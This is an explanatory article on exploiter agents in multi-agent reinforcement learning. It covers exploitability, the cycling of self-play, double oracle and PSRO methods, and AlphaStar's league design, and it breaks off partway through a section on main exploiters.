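# Exploiter agents in league training: finding an agent's weaknesses while it is being trained

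## What exploiters are and what self-play can miss

An exploiter is an agent trained only to beat one other agent, or one fixed group of agents, and it need not play well against anyone else. Developers of game-playing systems train exploiters because the games an exploiter wins show where its target is weak, and the target can then train on those games. Even a strong agent can have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. In April 2019, days after OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, OpenAI opened the system to the public. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how one team beat it ten times in a row by spreading out across the map, refusing group fights and using invisibility,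 which the system handled badly.

### Policies, ratings and best responses

An agent chooses its moves using a policy, a function that takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns a probability for each possible action. In OpenAI Five, the policy is a neural network with about 159 million adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning tunes such parameters by trial and error. The agent plays and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of each game.

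Most of the games in this literature are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. (A Dota 2 team counts as one player for this purpose.) The obvious measure of skill in such a game is the win rate, the share of games an agent wins against some set of opponents. The Elo rating, which comes from chess, condenses many results into one number per player. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the model predicts that A beats B with probability

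1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time.

One number per player is enough only if the game is transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents cancel out its losses to others. Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic. If one player always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, each wins one match and loses one in a round robin, so all three end up with the same Elo rating. The Elo model then predicts an even contest for every pairing, although every result is certain in advance.

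Game theory offers a measure that does not depend on who happens to be in the tournament. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent; against a player who always plays rock, it is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors both players choose each action a third of the time. The average score that a player gets when both sides play an equilibrium is the value of the game, written v\*. Exploitability is then the distance between that value and what a policy π gets against its worst opponent:

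exploitability(π) = v\* − v(π, b(π)),

where b(π) is the best response to π and v(π, b(π)) is π's average score against it. (In games where the two seats differ, the usual definition averages this over both seats.) With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each loses 0.25 per game to steady paper, so the exploitability is 0.25. Only the even mixture reaches 0.

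Nobody can compute b(π) exactly in a large game. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, for example, has around 10^160 decision points, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability*. They instead freeze the policy under examination, so that the other side faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Whatever that side learns is an approximate best response, which is what an exploiter is in game-theoretic terms. Its winnings are a lower bound on the target's exploitability, since a perfect best response would win at least as much.

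### How self-play goes round in circles

In self-play, an agent trains against its own current version, sometimes with past versions mixed in. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Self-play always provides an opponent of about the right strength, because the copy improves along with the agent. Against a much weaker opponent, the agent would win nearly every game and learn almost nothing.

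Balduzzi and colleagues note that self-play relies on transitivity, the assumption that a version which beats the last one also beats all those before it. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose version 1 always plays rock, and each round of training finds the exact best response to the current version. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors, and version 4 plays rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in 100% of games, so a developer who tracks only that win rate sees constant improvement. Yet version 301 is identical to version 1, and every version has an exploitability of 1.

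Real agents rarely cycle so neatly, but they do forget how to beat their past versions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared training methods in a simplified setting with one map, one match-up and no exploiters. Pure self-play gave an Elo rating of 1,519, and the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, was 46%. When half the training games were instead against past versions, with more games against those the agent found hardest, the lowest win rate rose to 71%, but the Elo rating barely reflected the improvement (1,540).

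Training against the past is an old idea. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, not just to the latest move. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact course of this in rock-paper-scissors. The players choose rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. They still go round the cycle, but each run is longer than the last and the running totals even out:

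| Steps played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain per game for a best response to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.02 |

The last column is calculated from the counts. After nine steps, a player who answers the average with rock beats the five scissors, loses to the three papers and ties once, for a net gain of 2 in 9 games. At the steps in the table, the gain equals 2/(3√t), where t is the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the average approaches a Nash equilibrium, but sometimes more slowly than here. Wang constructs a game with ten actions per player in which halving the gain takes about eight times as many steps.

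The guarantee covers the average of all the strategies played, not the newest one. At step 900 of the example, the player is still choosing a single action, and an opponent who knew which one could beat it every time. This matters because developers usually deploy the newest policy. Berner and colleagues liken their method to fictitious play, except that OpenAI Five uses its latest policy instead of an average one.

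The second gap, probably the more serious one for large games, is that self-play can miss whole strategies. Unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, who can see all three options, a StarCraft agent has to discover its options, and Vinyals and colleagues explain why it may fail to find some of them. If an agent has learned to fight well with ground units, its first clumsy attempts to build aircraft will lose games, so training steers it away from aircraft long before it could learn to use them. Its copies avoid aircraft too, and mixing in past versions does not help because none of them used aircraft either. The agent then never practises against a competent air attack. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft II.

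An exploiter has only one target, so its training rewards any plan that beats that target, even one that would fail against most other opponents. An agent trained to beat everyone has less incentive to learn such a plan because it would lose too many of its other games. The exploiter still has to discover the plan during training, which is one reason AlphaStar's exploiters, like its other agents, started from a policy that imitates human games. AlphaStar's league, a population of learning agents and frozen copies, used exploiters as regular training opponents. An earlier method, policy space response oracles (PSRO), builds a population out of successive best responses.

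### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

A player can have a high win rate and still be as exploitable as possible. For example, a player who always chooses rock wins 99% of its games against a field of 99 players who always choose scissors and one who always chooses paper. Without the paper player, it wins every game, and the results don't show that paper would always beat it. The equilibrium player, who chooses evenly at random among the three moves, wins only a third of its games against the same field and ties another third. It would rank far below the rock player in a tournament, even though no opponent can gain an advantage over it on average.

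The same arithmetic holds for a more realistic agent. If an agent wins 99% of its games against a thousand varied opponents, adding one opponent that it never beats lowers its average only to 98.9%, a drop that is easy to miss. But an opponent who can choose any strategy will use that one in every game, and the agent will win 0% of them. Testing the agent against more opponents of the familiar kinds does not reveal the problem. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks plainly inferior may belong to a cycle that observers have only partly seen. For example, someone who has seen rock and paper played, but never scissors, would conclude that paper is better than rock.

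In real games, two agents can be evenly matched against each other and still differ greatly in how exploitable they are. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a poker program of the same name, cites two other programs, Act1 and Slumbot, that finished second and third in the annual computer poker competition. When they played each other, the difference was within 20 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game, a statistical tie. A search for weaknesses in each found Act1 less exploitable by 1,300 thousandths. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750. In competitive Pokémon, Yu's *PokaiTrainer* (2026) reports two versions of one agent that share a neural network but differ in how they turn their look-ahead search into a choice of moves. Only one version computes an approximate equilibrium at each decision. Over 2,048 games against each other they were about even,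 with the version without the equilibrium winning 51.7%. An opponent built to exploit them won 83.6% of its games against that version and 49.6% against the other. The opponent could see the agent's strategy and the game's hidden information, so 83.6% probably overstates what an ordinary player could manage, but this advantage does not easily explain the difference between the two versions.

Exploitability is not a full measure of skill either. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play with an agent that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but nobody would call them equally good. The winning line is much harder to find against the strong agent, so they suggest also looking at how much training an exploiter needs before it succeeds. OpenAI Five is closer to the strong chess agent, since only 29 of the 3,193 teams that played it won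 at least one game. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that nobody found the sort of easy exploit that hand-programmed bots suffer from. That seems fair, although the team that won ten games in a row had plainly found something it could repeat.

### Find, feed back, repair

For an exploiter to make the agent meant for use, usually called the main agent, more robust, it has to find a weakness, the weakness has to enter the main agent's training data, and the resulting fix has to work against variants of the attack. Any of these steps can fail, so an exploiter can win without making the main agent more robust.

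An exploiter fails to find weaknesses when it makes no early progress. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against saved versions of a chess agent. The exploiters beat the version saved after 50,000 training batches, but none saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers suspect that the exploiters, which started from random play, never won a game they could learn from against the later versions. If so, their failure is weak evidence that those versions had no weaknesses.

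Feeding exploits back into training can fail to fix a weakness even when the pool of opponents includes a player that exploits it. AlphaStar's training produced almost 900 frozen players. If the main agent drew its opponents from them with equal probability, it would face an exploit used by only one player in about one game in 900, and it could lose every such game with almost no effect on its average win rate. Vinyals and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing opponents unevenly.

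Repairing a weakness is the hardest step to verify. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest fix for an agent that loses to paper is to switch to scissors, but then it loses to rock. In more complex games, an agent may learn to counter the exact sequence of moves that beat it and still lose to a slightly different one.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes all three steps in an earlier bot that played Dota 2 one against one, with human players as the exploiters. During a tournament week in August 2017, the professional Pajkatt beat the bot by buying a magic wand unusually early. The bot had never trained against an early wand because OpenAI restricted its training to a list of approved purchases. OpenAI added this one to the list and trained the bot further. Three days later the bot beat Sumail, a top one-against-one player, 6–0, and Sumail called it unbeatable. At a public event during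 the tournament, players then played more than 1,000 games against it and found three more kinds of exploit. One of them also began with an unusual purchase, a pair of items that let the human outrun the bot and get an early kill.

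## Growing a population by best responses

The most direct way to use exploiters in training is to keep all of them. A developer starts a population with a single strategy, then repeatedly adds the best response to the current population until no response gains anything. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) turned this loop into an algorithm called double oracle. Policy space response oracles (PSRO) uses the same loop but finds responses with reinforcement learning instead of exact calculation.

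### Double oracle

McMahan and colleagues wanted a robot to cross a building while an adversary watched for it with hidden sensors. The robot chooses a path, the adversary chooses where to put the sensors, and whatever the robot loses by being seen or taking detours counts as the adversary's gain. Linear programming can find a Nash equilibrium of such a game, but it has to consider every path and every placement, and their numbers grow quickly. Two sensors and 100 possible locations give 4,950 placements. Finding the best response to a known opponent is much easier. If the robot knows how likely each placement is, it only has to solve a shortest-path problem.

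Double oracle takes advantage of this by working on a small part of the game. Each player has a short list of strategies, which starts with just one. In every round, the algorithm computes the equilibrium of the game in which both players may use only the strategies on their lists. Then each player's oracle, the procedure that computes best responses, searches the whole game for a best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy and adds it to the player's list.

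The algorithm uses the same answers to decide when to stop. Suppose the robot's best path against the adversary's mixture costs 8. The value of the game is then at least 8, because the adversary can always play that mixture. Suppose also that the most damaging placement against the robot's mixture costs the robot 11. The value is then at most 11, because the robot can hold its average cost to 11 by playing that mixture. The algorithm stops when the two bounds meet or come within a chosen distance of each other.

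If the game is finite and the oracles are exact, double oracle always ends in an equilibrium. There are only finitely many strategies to add, so eventually a round adds nothing new to the lists. Neither player then has a better answer anywhere in the game, so the equilibrium of the lists is also an equilibrium of the full game. The lists may have to grow until they contain every strategy, but in the robot experiments they stayed short. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible placements, double oracle needed 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the full game directly took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran low on memory. However, the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds in games that unfold over several moves.

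### From double oracle to PSRO

In StarCraft or poker, a strategy is a whole policy, and nobody can compute the best one exactly. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let a learning algorithm act as the oracle. PSRO repeats the following steps:

1. **Payoff table.** Every policy in one player's population plays many games against every policy in the other's, and the average results go into a table. The population usually starts with a single policy that acts at random.
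2. **Meta-strategy.** A solver turns the table into a probability mixture over the population. To imitate double oracle, it computes the Nash equilibrium of the table.
3. **Oracle.** A new policy trains by reinforcement learning against frozen opponents drawn from the meta-strategy.
4. **New member.** The trained policy joins the population as a frozen player and plays the existing members to fill in the missing entries of the table.
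5. **Stopping rule.** The process ends when new policies gain nothing against the meta-strategy, or less than some threshold. In practice it often ends when the computing budget runs out.

Each new policy is an exploiter trained against the current mixture. No main agent keeps learning, so the solver repairs weaknesses by moving probability in the meta-strategy away from policies that lose to the new one. A run therefore produces a mixture, and a player who uses it draws one policy at the start of each game.

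Lanctot and colleagues tested whether this makes agents less dependent on the opponents they trained with. They used a laser-tag game in which two agents earn points by hitting each other with a light beam. Pairs of agents that had learned only against each other lost 34% of their reward on one map and 72% on another when matched with agents from a separate but identical run. A parallel version of PSRO with ten levels of responses cut these losses to 5.5% and 15%. Using only the newest policy instead of the whole mixture raised the loss on the first map to 14.7% but lowered it on the second to 11.8%.

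### Rock-paper-scissors with a good oracle and a weak one

With exact payoffs, exact best responses and a Nash meta-strategy, PSRO is simply double oracle and has the same guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors it needs all three strategies. Both players can share one population here because the game is symmetric:

| Round | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
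| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | One third each | None does better | 0 |

In round 2 the equilibrium puts all its weight on Paper, since Paper beats Rock and ties with itself. Scissors beats Paper, so it joins the population next. Self-play would then go back to Rock, but PSRO has kept Rock and Paper, so the solver's table now covers the whole cycle and the solver returns an even mixture of the three.

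Now suppose the oracle cannot find Scissors, perhaps because Scissors needs long practice before it wins anything, like aircraft in StarCraft. Round 1 goes as before, and Paper joins Rock. In round 2 the target is Paper again, but the oracle can find only Rock, which loses every game, and Paper, which ties. It returns Paper, which is already in the population and gains nothing, so the process stops and reports an equilibrium with zero exploitability. The true exploitability is 1, because Scissors would win every game.

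The output doesn't show the mistake. The payoff table is correct for the strategies it includes, and more games per pairing would only make it more precise. Further rounds would return Paper again. The failed run looks better than the successful one because it converged sooner. Every method that relies on exploiters has this problem, because a search that finds no weakness can look the same whether or not one exists.

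In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) call such an end point a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures that neither player can improve on using the strategies its oracle can find. For an oracle limited to Rock and Paper, always playing Paper qualifies. They also prove that if both oracles always come within ε of the best possible score, no player can gain more than ε by deviating from the result. But developers do not know ε for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the example ε is 1, which makes the bound uninformative because no opponent could ever gain more than 1 per game. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues suggests reading such a result as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (Nash equilibrium).

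According to the same survey, PSRO with a Nash meta-strategy still converges with an inexact oracle if the oracle always has some chance of finding a profitable response and the process runs for long enough. A run that stops at the first failure does not meet the second condition. But more attempts may not show whether the oracle meets the first. An oracle that finds Scissors in 5% of its training runs has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so a developer who has seen 20 failures cannot tell it from an oracle that will never find Scissors, however many times it is run.

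Sometimes one of the two oracles can be exact, which is enough to establish how well the other side does in the worst case. Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026), in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, let attackers choose from a fixed list of hand-written tactics, so the attackers' oracle can try them all. The defenders' oracle uses reinforcement learning to decide how much of the map each defender sees. Because it might miss a better choice, the researchers call the outcome only an approximate empirical equilibrium. On a 200-point map modelled on city streets, the method reduced the expected number of captured flags from two to zero. Because the attackers' search was exhaustive, that zero holds against every tactic on the list, apart from sampling error, but it may not hold against other tactics.

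### Choosing the mixture to respond to

Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods differ only in their meta-strategy. Putting all the probability on the newest member gives iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Equal probabilities give fictitious play, and the equilibrium of the table gives double oracle.

In the example, equal probabilities take longer to add Scissors to the population. Against an even mixture of Rock and Paper, Paper gains 0.5 per game on average and Scissors gains 0, so the oracle returns a second copy of Paper. Scissors becomes the clear best response only when the population contains three copies of Paper. With equilibrium probabilities, the oracle returns Scissors immediately, because the equilibrium of Rock and Paper is to always play Paper.

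But in larger games, a policy that trains only against the members in the equilibrium gets no practice against anything else, and it may play badly when an opponent does something those members don't. Lanctot and colleagues compromise by giving every member a minimum probability. Their solver, projected replicator dynamics, raises a member's probability when it scores above average and lowers it when it scores below, but never to less than γ divided by the number of members. With γ = 0.4 and ten members, each appears in at least 4% of the games. They tried several values in Leduc poker, a research game with six cards and two rounds of betting. A γ of 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, while 0.1 was best for beating a fixed set of opponents.

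Later researchers have mixed the equilibrium with a uniform distribution or with earlier targets, or stopped the solver before it reaches the equilibrium. AlphaStar's league instead uses prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which samples opponents according to win rates, without calculating an equilibrium.

### Why a new member can make the mixture worse

As a population grows, its equilibrium mixture can become easier to exploit, even with exact oracles. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies, here called A, B and C. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and A ties with C.

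The population starts with A, which loses 1 point per game to its best response, B. Once B joins, the equilibrium of the game limited to A and B is to always play B, because B beats A. But B loses 2 points per game to C, which is not yet in the population, so exploitability has doubled from 1 to 2. (McAleer and colleagues add up both players' losses, so their figures are 2 and 4.) The next round adds C and reduces exploitability to zero, but a developer whose budget ran out after B would have been better off with A.

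In a nine-strategy game of the same kind, exploitability rises in every round except the last. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) states that the increase can be arbitrarily large. Exploitability can also rise with learned oracles. In a game where the players move over a continuous landscape, McAleer and colleagues found that PSRO needed about five million training games to return to the exploitability of its random starting policy.

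Anytime PSRO instead looks for the mixture over the population with the smallest worst-case loss against any opponent in the full game. In the example, that means playing A two thirds of the time and B one third. B and C then each gain 2/3 of a point per game against the mixture, which is less than A lost when played alone. If the calculation is exact, the worst-case loss never rises as the population grows, because every earlier mixture is still available.

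For large games, Anytime PSRO trains a single opponent while the mixture adjusts to it. It therefore depends on a learned response again, and the proof no longer applies. In tests on Leduc poker and larger games, exploitability rarely rose. However, if the oracle cannot find Scissors, Anytime PSRO would also rate Paper as unexploitable. McAleer and colleagues add that the method can get stuck if its best responses are copies of policies it already has.

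### Judging a response by what it adds

Anytime PSRO still adds a response without checking how much the enlarged population gains from it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, argue that PSRO has been missing this check. They prove that for any solver that uses only the current payoff table, there is a game in which PSRO, even with an exact oracle, either fails to reach an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, a solver with information about the full game would need only a few rounds.

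Global PSRO begins each round with several mixtures, one from an ordinary solver and the rest random. A single neural network takes each mixture as input and learns a response to it. For each response, the method estimates how exploitable the population would be if that response joined, assuming the population always plays its least exploitable mixture. It adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

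The largest test was Goofspiel, a card game in which both players bid at the same time, with 13 cards. All methods had the same number of training steps, and lower scores are better:

| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal probabilities | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.366 |
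| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |

The best of the other methods at the end, which stores its whole population in one network, reached 0.132. In the smaller games where the researchers tested it, selecting among Global PSRO's candidates at random removed much of its advantage, so having more candidates was not enough to explain that advantage. The projected replicator dynamics that Lanctot and colleagues introduced to reduce overfitting did worst of the methods in the table, which suggests that the right meta-strategy depends on the game and the budget.

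The Goofspiel scores come from learned opponents, so they would not reflect any weakness those opponents missed. But Global PSRO also did better in Leduc poker and in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. In the much smaller Kuhn poker, PSRO with a Nash equilibrium did about as well or slightly better.

### The cost of each response

PSRO trains at least one new policy per round, and most of what that policy learns is not new. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe this for simulated eleven-a-side football in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*. A policy trained from scratch has to relearn how to dribble towards the opponent's goal before it can learn to beat the current mixture. Starting from the previous round's policy takes much less computing, but the resulting teams play in similar styles. Song and colleagues accepted this trade-off and varied the reward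 function to make the styles more diverse. The trade-off is a problem for finding weaknesses, because a policy that starts with its predecessor's habits is less likely to try an unfamiliar attack.

Lanctot and colleagues reduced the waiting time, with some loss of accuracy, by training a fixed number of responses in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of the others. In two-player Leduc poker, both the parallel version and ordinary PSRO improved faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, a method that learns an average of past strategies. Both later levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play reached a lower exploitability.

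Another saving comes from using the same games to train several players' responses. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) record one set of games in which all players follow the current meta-strategy, then compute every player's response from it. With two players, this halves the number of games used for training responses.

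The simplest version works in Kuhn poker, where the record covers every situation, but in Leduc poker it stalls at a higher exploitability than PSRO. The record contains only the moves that the current mixture makes, and a good response may depend on others, so relying on the record can make a good oracle weak. In round 2 of rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players would choose Paper in every recorded game, and the record would contain no evidence about Scissors.

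To counter this, the researchers let the players try out the responses they are still learning while the games are recorded. In Leduc poker, using these responses half the time brought exploitability close to PSRO's with half as many training games. Going back to separate training in every tenth round closed the remaining gap.

They also prove that if each oracle comes within ε of the best response to the altered mixture, the final result is within ε + 2Rδ of an equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs and δ is the share of exploratory play. At δ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the second term equals R, the entire range of payoffs, so the bound guarantees nothing. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments, which is reasonable for Leduc poker because the researchers could calculate exploitability exactly.

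### Language models as oracles

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the oracle. It writes each response as a computer program instead of learning one by trial and error. The model receives the rules of the game and either the code of the current opponents or a description of how they play. In the simplest version, its first attempt joins the population. In a second version, the program plays against the mixture, and the model revises it if it loses, up to ten times. The strongest version uses AlphaEvolve, which generates many variants of a program and develops the ones that score best.

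The researchers ran 20 rounds with each version in matches of 100 hands of Leduc poker, then tested the final mixtures against three fixed opponents. One always called, one folded whenever it could, and one played a near-exact equilibrium for a single hand. The average loss to the most difficult opponent was 19.6 for first attempts, 9.8 with revisions and 4.4 with AlphaEvolve. PSRO with a reinforcement learning oracle lost 58.4. The three language-model versions differed only in their oracle, so the comparison is fairly direct evidence of how much the oracle matters. The losses only partly measure exploitability, because the most difficult opponent was always the equilibrium player, which doesn't try to exploit anyone. An exploiter trained against the mixture might win considerably more.

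They also tested the method in matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, mostly from past competitions. These programs follow patterns that an opponent can learn to predict. With AlphaEvolve, the mixture won an average of 50.5 more throws per match than it lost, and its worst result was a net loss of 25.2. With revisions, the average was higher (159.8), but the worst loss was also larger (37.7). PSRO with reinforcement learning had a net loss of 108.9 on average and 423.2 at worst. When the language model received no information about its opponents, the average was still 135.3, but the worst loss rose to 614.2.

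A language model may produce strategies that trial and error would be unlikely to discover, which could help with the Scissors problem. But it will also miss some strategies, and Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle games as large as StarCraft.

They also ran into the drawback of Nash meta-strategies. The equilibrium often put most of its probability on the newest counter-policy, as it did with Paper in round 2. If the prompt included only members with enough probability, it might contain a single opponent. Hennes and colleagues suspect that the language model then wrote programs that beat this opponent but were brittle against the rest of the population. Always including the five most probable members generally gave better results.

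## How AlphaStar's exploiters were trained

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, has main agents that learn throughout the run while exploiters train alongside them. PSRO, by contrast, freezes each new policy after training it, so no single agent keeps improving. DeepMind compares AlphaStar's exploiters to friends who play particular strategies to help someone improve at StarCraft.

StarCraft II has three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. For each race, Vinyals and colleagues trained one main agent, one main exploiter, which targets the main agents, and two league exploiters, which target all the frozen players in the league. The resulting twelve learners trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. The three types differ only in whom they play, when they add a frozen copy to the league, and whether they then start again:

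| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all frozen players; 15% forgotten main players and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or frozen copies of them if it rarely wins | PFSP against all frozen players |
| Saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
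| After saving | Continues | Always resets | Resets with 25% probability |

A step is one decision by the agent, which includes choosing when to look at the game again (370 milliseconds later on average). A reset returns an exploiter's network to its starting point, an agent trained to imitate human players, but the copy saved just before the reset stays in the league.

This method trained the agents that reached Grandmaster level in 2019. A preliminary version of AlphaStar, which played two professionals in December 2018, used a different league. DeepMind (2019) wrote in January 2019 that new competitors in that league branched off from existing ones, which then stopped learning, and that each competitor could have its own learning objective. The league for the Grandmaster-level agents had fixed roles and started only from agents that imitated humans, with nothing carried over from past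 experiments.

### The machinery

Each of the twelve learners used 256 cores of Google's TPUs, processors built for neural networks. Half the cores were used to choose moves in 16,000 simultaneous games, and the other half to update the network at about 50,000 steps per second, using each recorded step twice. The whole league ran 192,000 games at once on 3,072 TPU cores. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, so three quarters of the computing power went to agents that DeepMind did not intend to use outside training.

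A central coordinator estimated how often each player beat each of the others. It used these estimates in every rule for choosing opponents and in deciding when to reset exploiters. Additional machines played games only to improve the estimates.

Each learner trains only on the games it requests. A developer who rebuilt the league describes breaking this rule in a forum post, *Setting `policies_to_train` on a per-episode granularity*. At first, the main agent also learned from games that exploiters had requested. The exploiters fell behind, and the main agent increasingly learned to punish their mistakes with moves that stronger opponents could have exploited. Results improved once the developer excluded those games from the main agent's training. This was one informal test in a different game, but the problem is probably general, because an exploiter that has just been reset is a poor opponent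 to learn from.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Late in training, the equal probabilities of fictitious self-play waste most of the games, because the agent already beats most past players almost every time. Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) uses the agent's win rates instead. A learning agent A meets frozen player B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where x_B is A's estimated chance of beating B, and the sum runs over all the candidates C. The function f determines which opponents get more games. AlphaStar uses two versions:

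f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p and f_var(x) = x(1 − x).

The default, f_hard, favours the opponents that beat the agent most often and gives no games to opponents the agent always beats. The exponent p controls how strongly it favours the harder opponents. Vinyals and colleagues specify only that p is positive, but an open-source version of the league, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, uses p = 2 for main agents and league exploiters.

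Suppose the league has 900 frozen players. The main agent beats 899 of them 95% of the time, but it beats the last one, a successful exploiter, only 10% of the time. With p = 2, each ordinary player has a weight of 0.05² = 0.0025, for a total of about 2.25. The exploiter's weight is 0.9² = 0.81, so it gets 0.81 / 3.06, or about 26%, of the PFSP games. Other weightings give very different results:

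| Weighting | Exploiter's share of games |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.11% |
| x(1 − x) | 0.21% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 1 | 2.0% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 2 | 26% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 3 | 87% |

Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation to maximizing the agent's worst result instead of its average. With p = 2, the exploiter's share falls as the agent learns to beat it. The share is 10% when the agent wins half the games, 1.7% when it wins 80%, and the same as any other opponent's when it wins 95%. If the agent later forgets the defence, its win rate drops and the exploiter's share rises again.

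The table also shows that the method is sensitive to p. At p = 1, the other 899 players still take up nearly all the games, while at p = 3 a single opponent takes up most of them. The agent might then become worse against the rest before their win rates change enough to correct the balance. The right value depends on the size of the league, so AlphaStar's setting may not work for a league of 50.

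An agent that loses every game to a much stronger opponent has little to learn from, because it gets the same result whatever it tries. Yet f_hard would give that opponent the most games. The alternative, f_var, is highest at a win rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Main exploiters use f_var when they are losing badly, and so do struggling main agents.

### The main agent's opponents

A main agent has to stay good against every opponent, so it draws its opponents from three sources. One source, used in 35% of its games, is the current main agents, including those of the other two races. In DI-engine's version, if a main agent wins 30% or less of its games against another main agent, it plays frozen copies of that agent instead, chosen with f_var.

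Another 50% of the main agent's games use prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) across the whole league, which exposes it to exploits. The main agent never requests a game against an exploiter that is still learning, so it can learn from an attack only after the exploiter has saved a copy of itself.

The remaining 15% of games give the agent extra practice against past main exploiters that still beat it and past versions of the main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are none, these games go to self-play. DI-engine checks for exploiters first. If the agent wins less than 30% of its games against any past main exploiter, it plays one of them, chosen with the squared weighting. The code looks for those past versions of the main agents only if there is no such exploiter.

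These games considerably increase the pressure that a successful exploit puts on the main agent. In the example above, suppose that the exploiter is a former main exploiter, as are 130 of the 899 other players. It then gets about 71% of the 15%, because it competes with far fewer players for those games. It also gets 26% of the PFSP half, so the main agent would play about 24% of all its games against this one opponent.

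DI-engine counts a past version of the main agent as forgotten if the main agent beats it less than 70% of the time. This test also picks out recent copies that the main agent has not yet had time to surpass, because an agent wins only about half its games against a copy saved moments ago. The code contains an unused function that would deal with this by ignoring the most recent copies as long as win rates fall steadily from older copies to newer ones. That pattern is normal, and a real sign of forgetting is an older copy that is harder to beat than a newer one.

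Main agents never reset because they are the product of the whole process, and returning to the human-imitating agent would erase every repair accumulated in the network. The league keeps a record of their earlier play by saving copies of them at regular intervals, regardless of their results.

### Main exploiters

A main exploiter only has to beat the three current main agents, but even that is difficult at first. After several weeks of league training, a main agent is much stronger than the human-imitating agent that an exploiter starts from, so a new exploiter may lose almost every game and learn very little.

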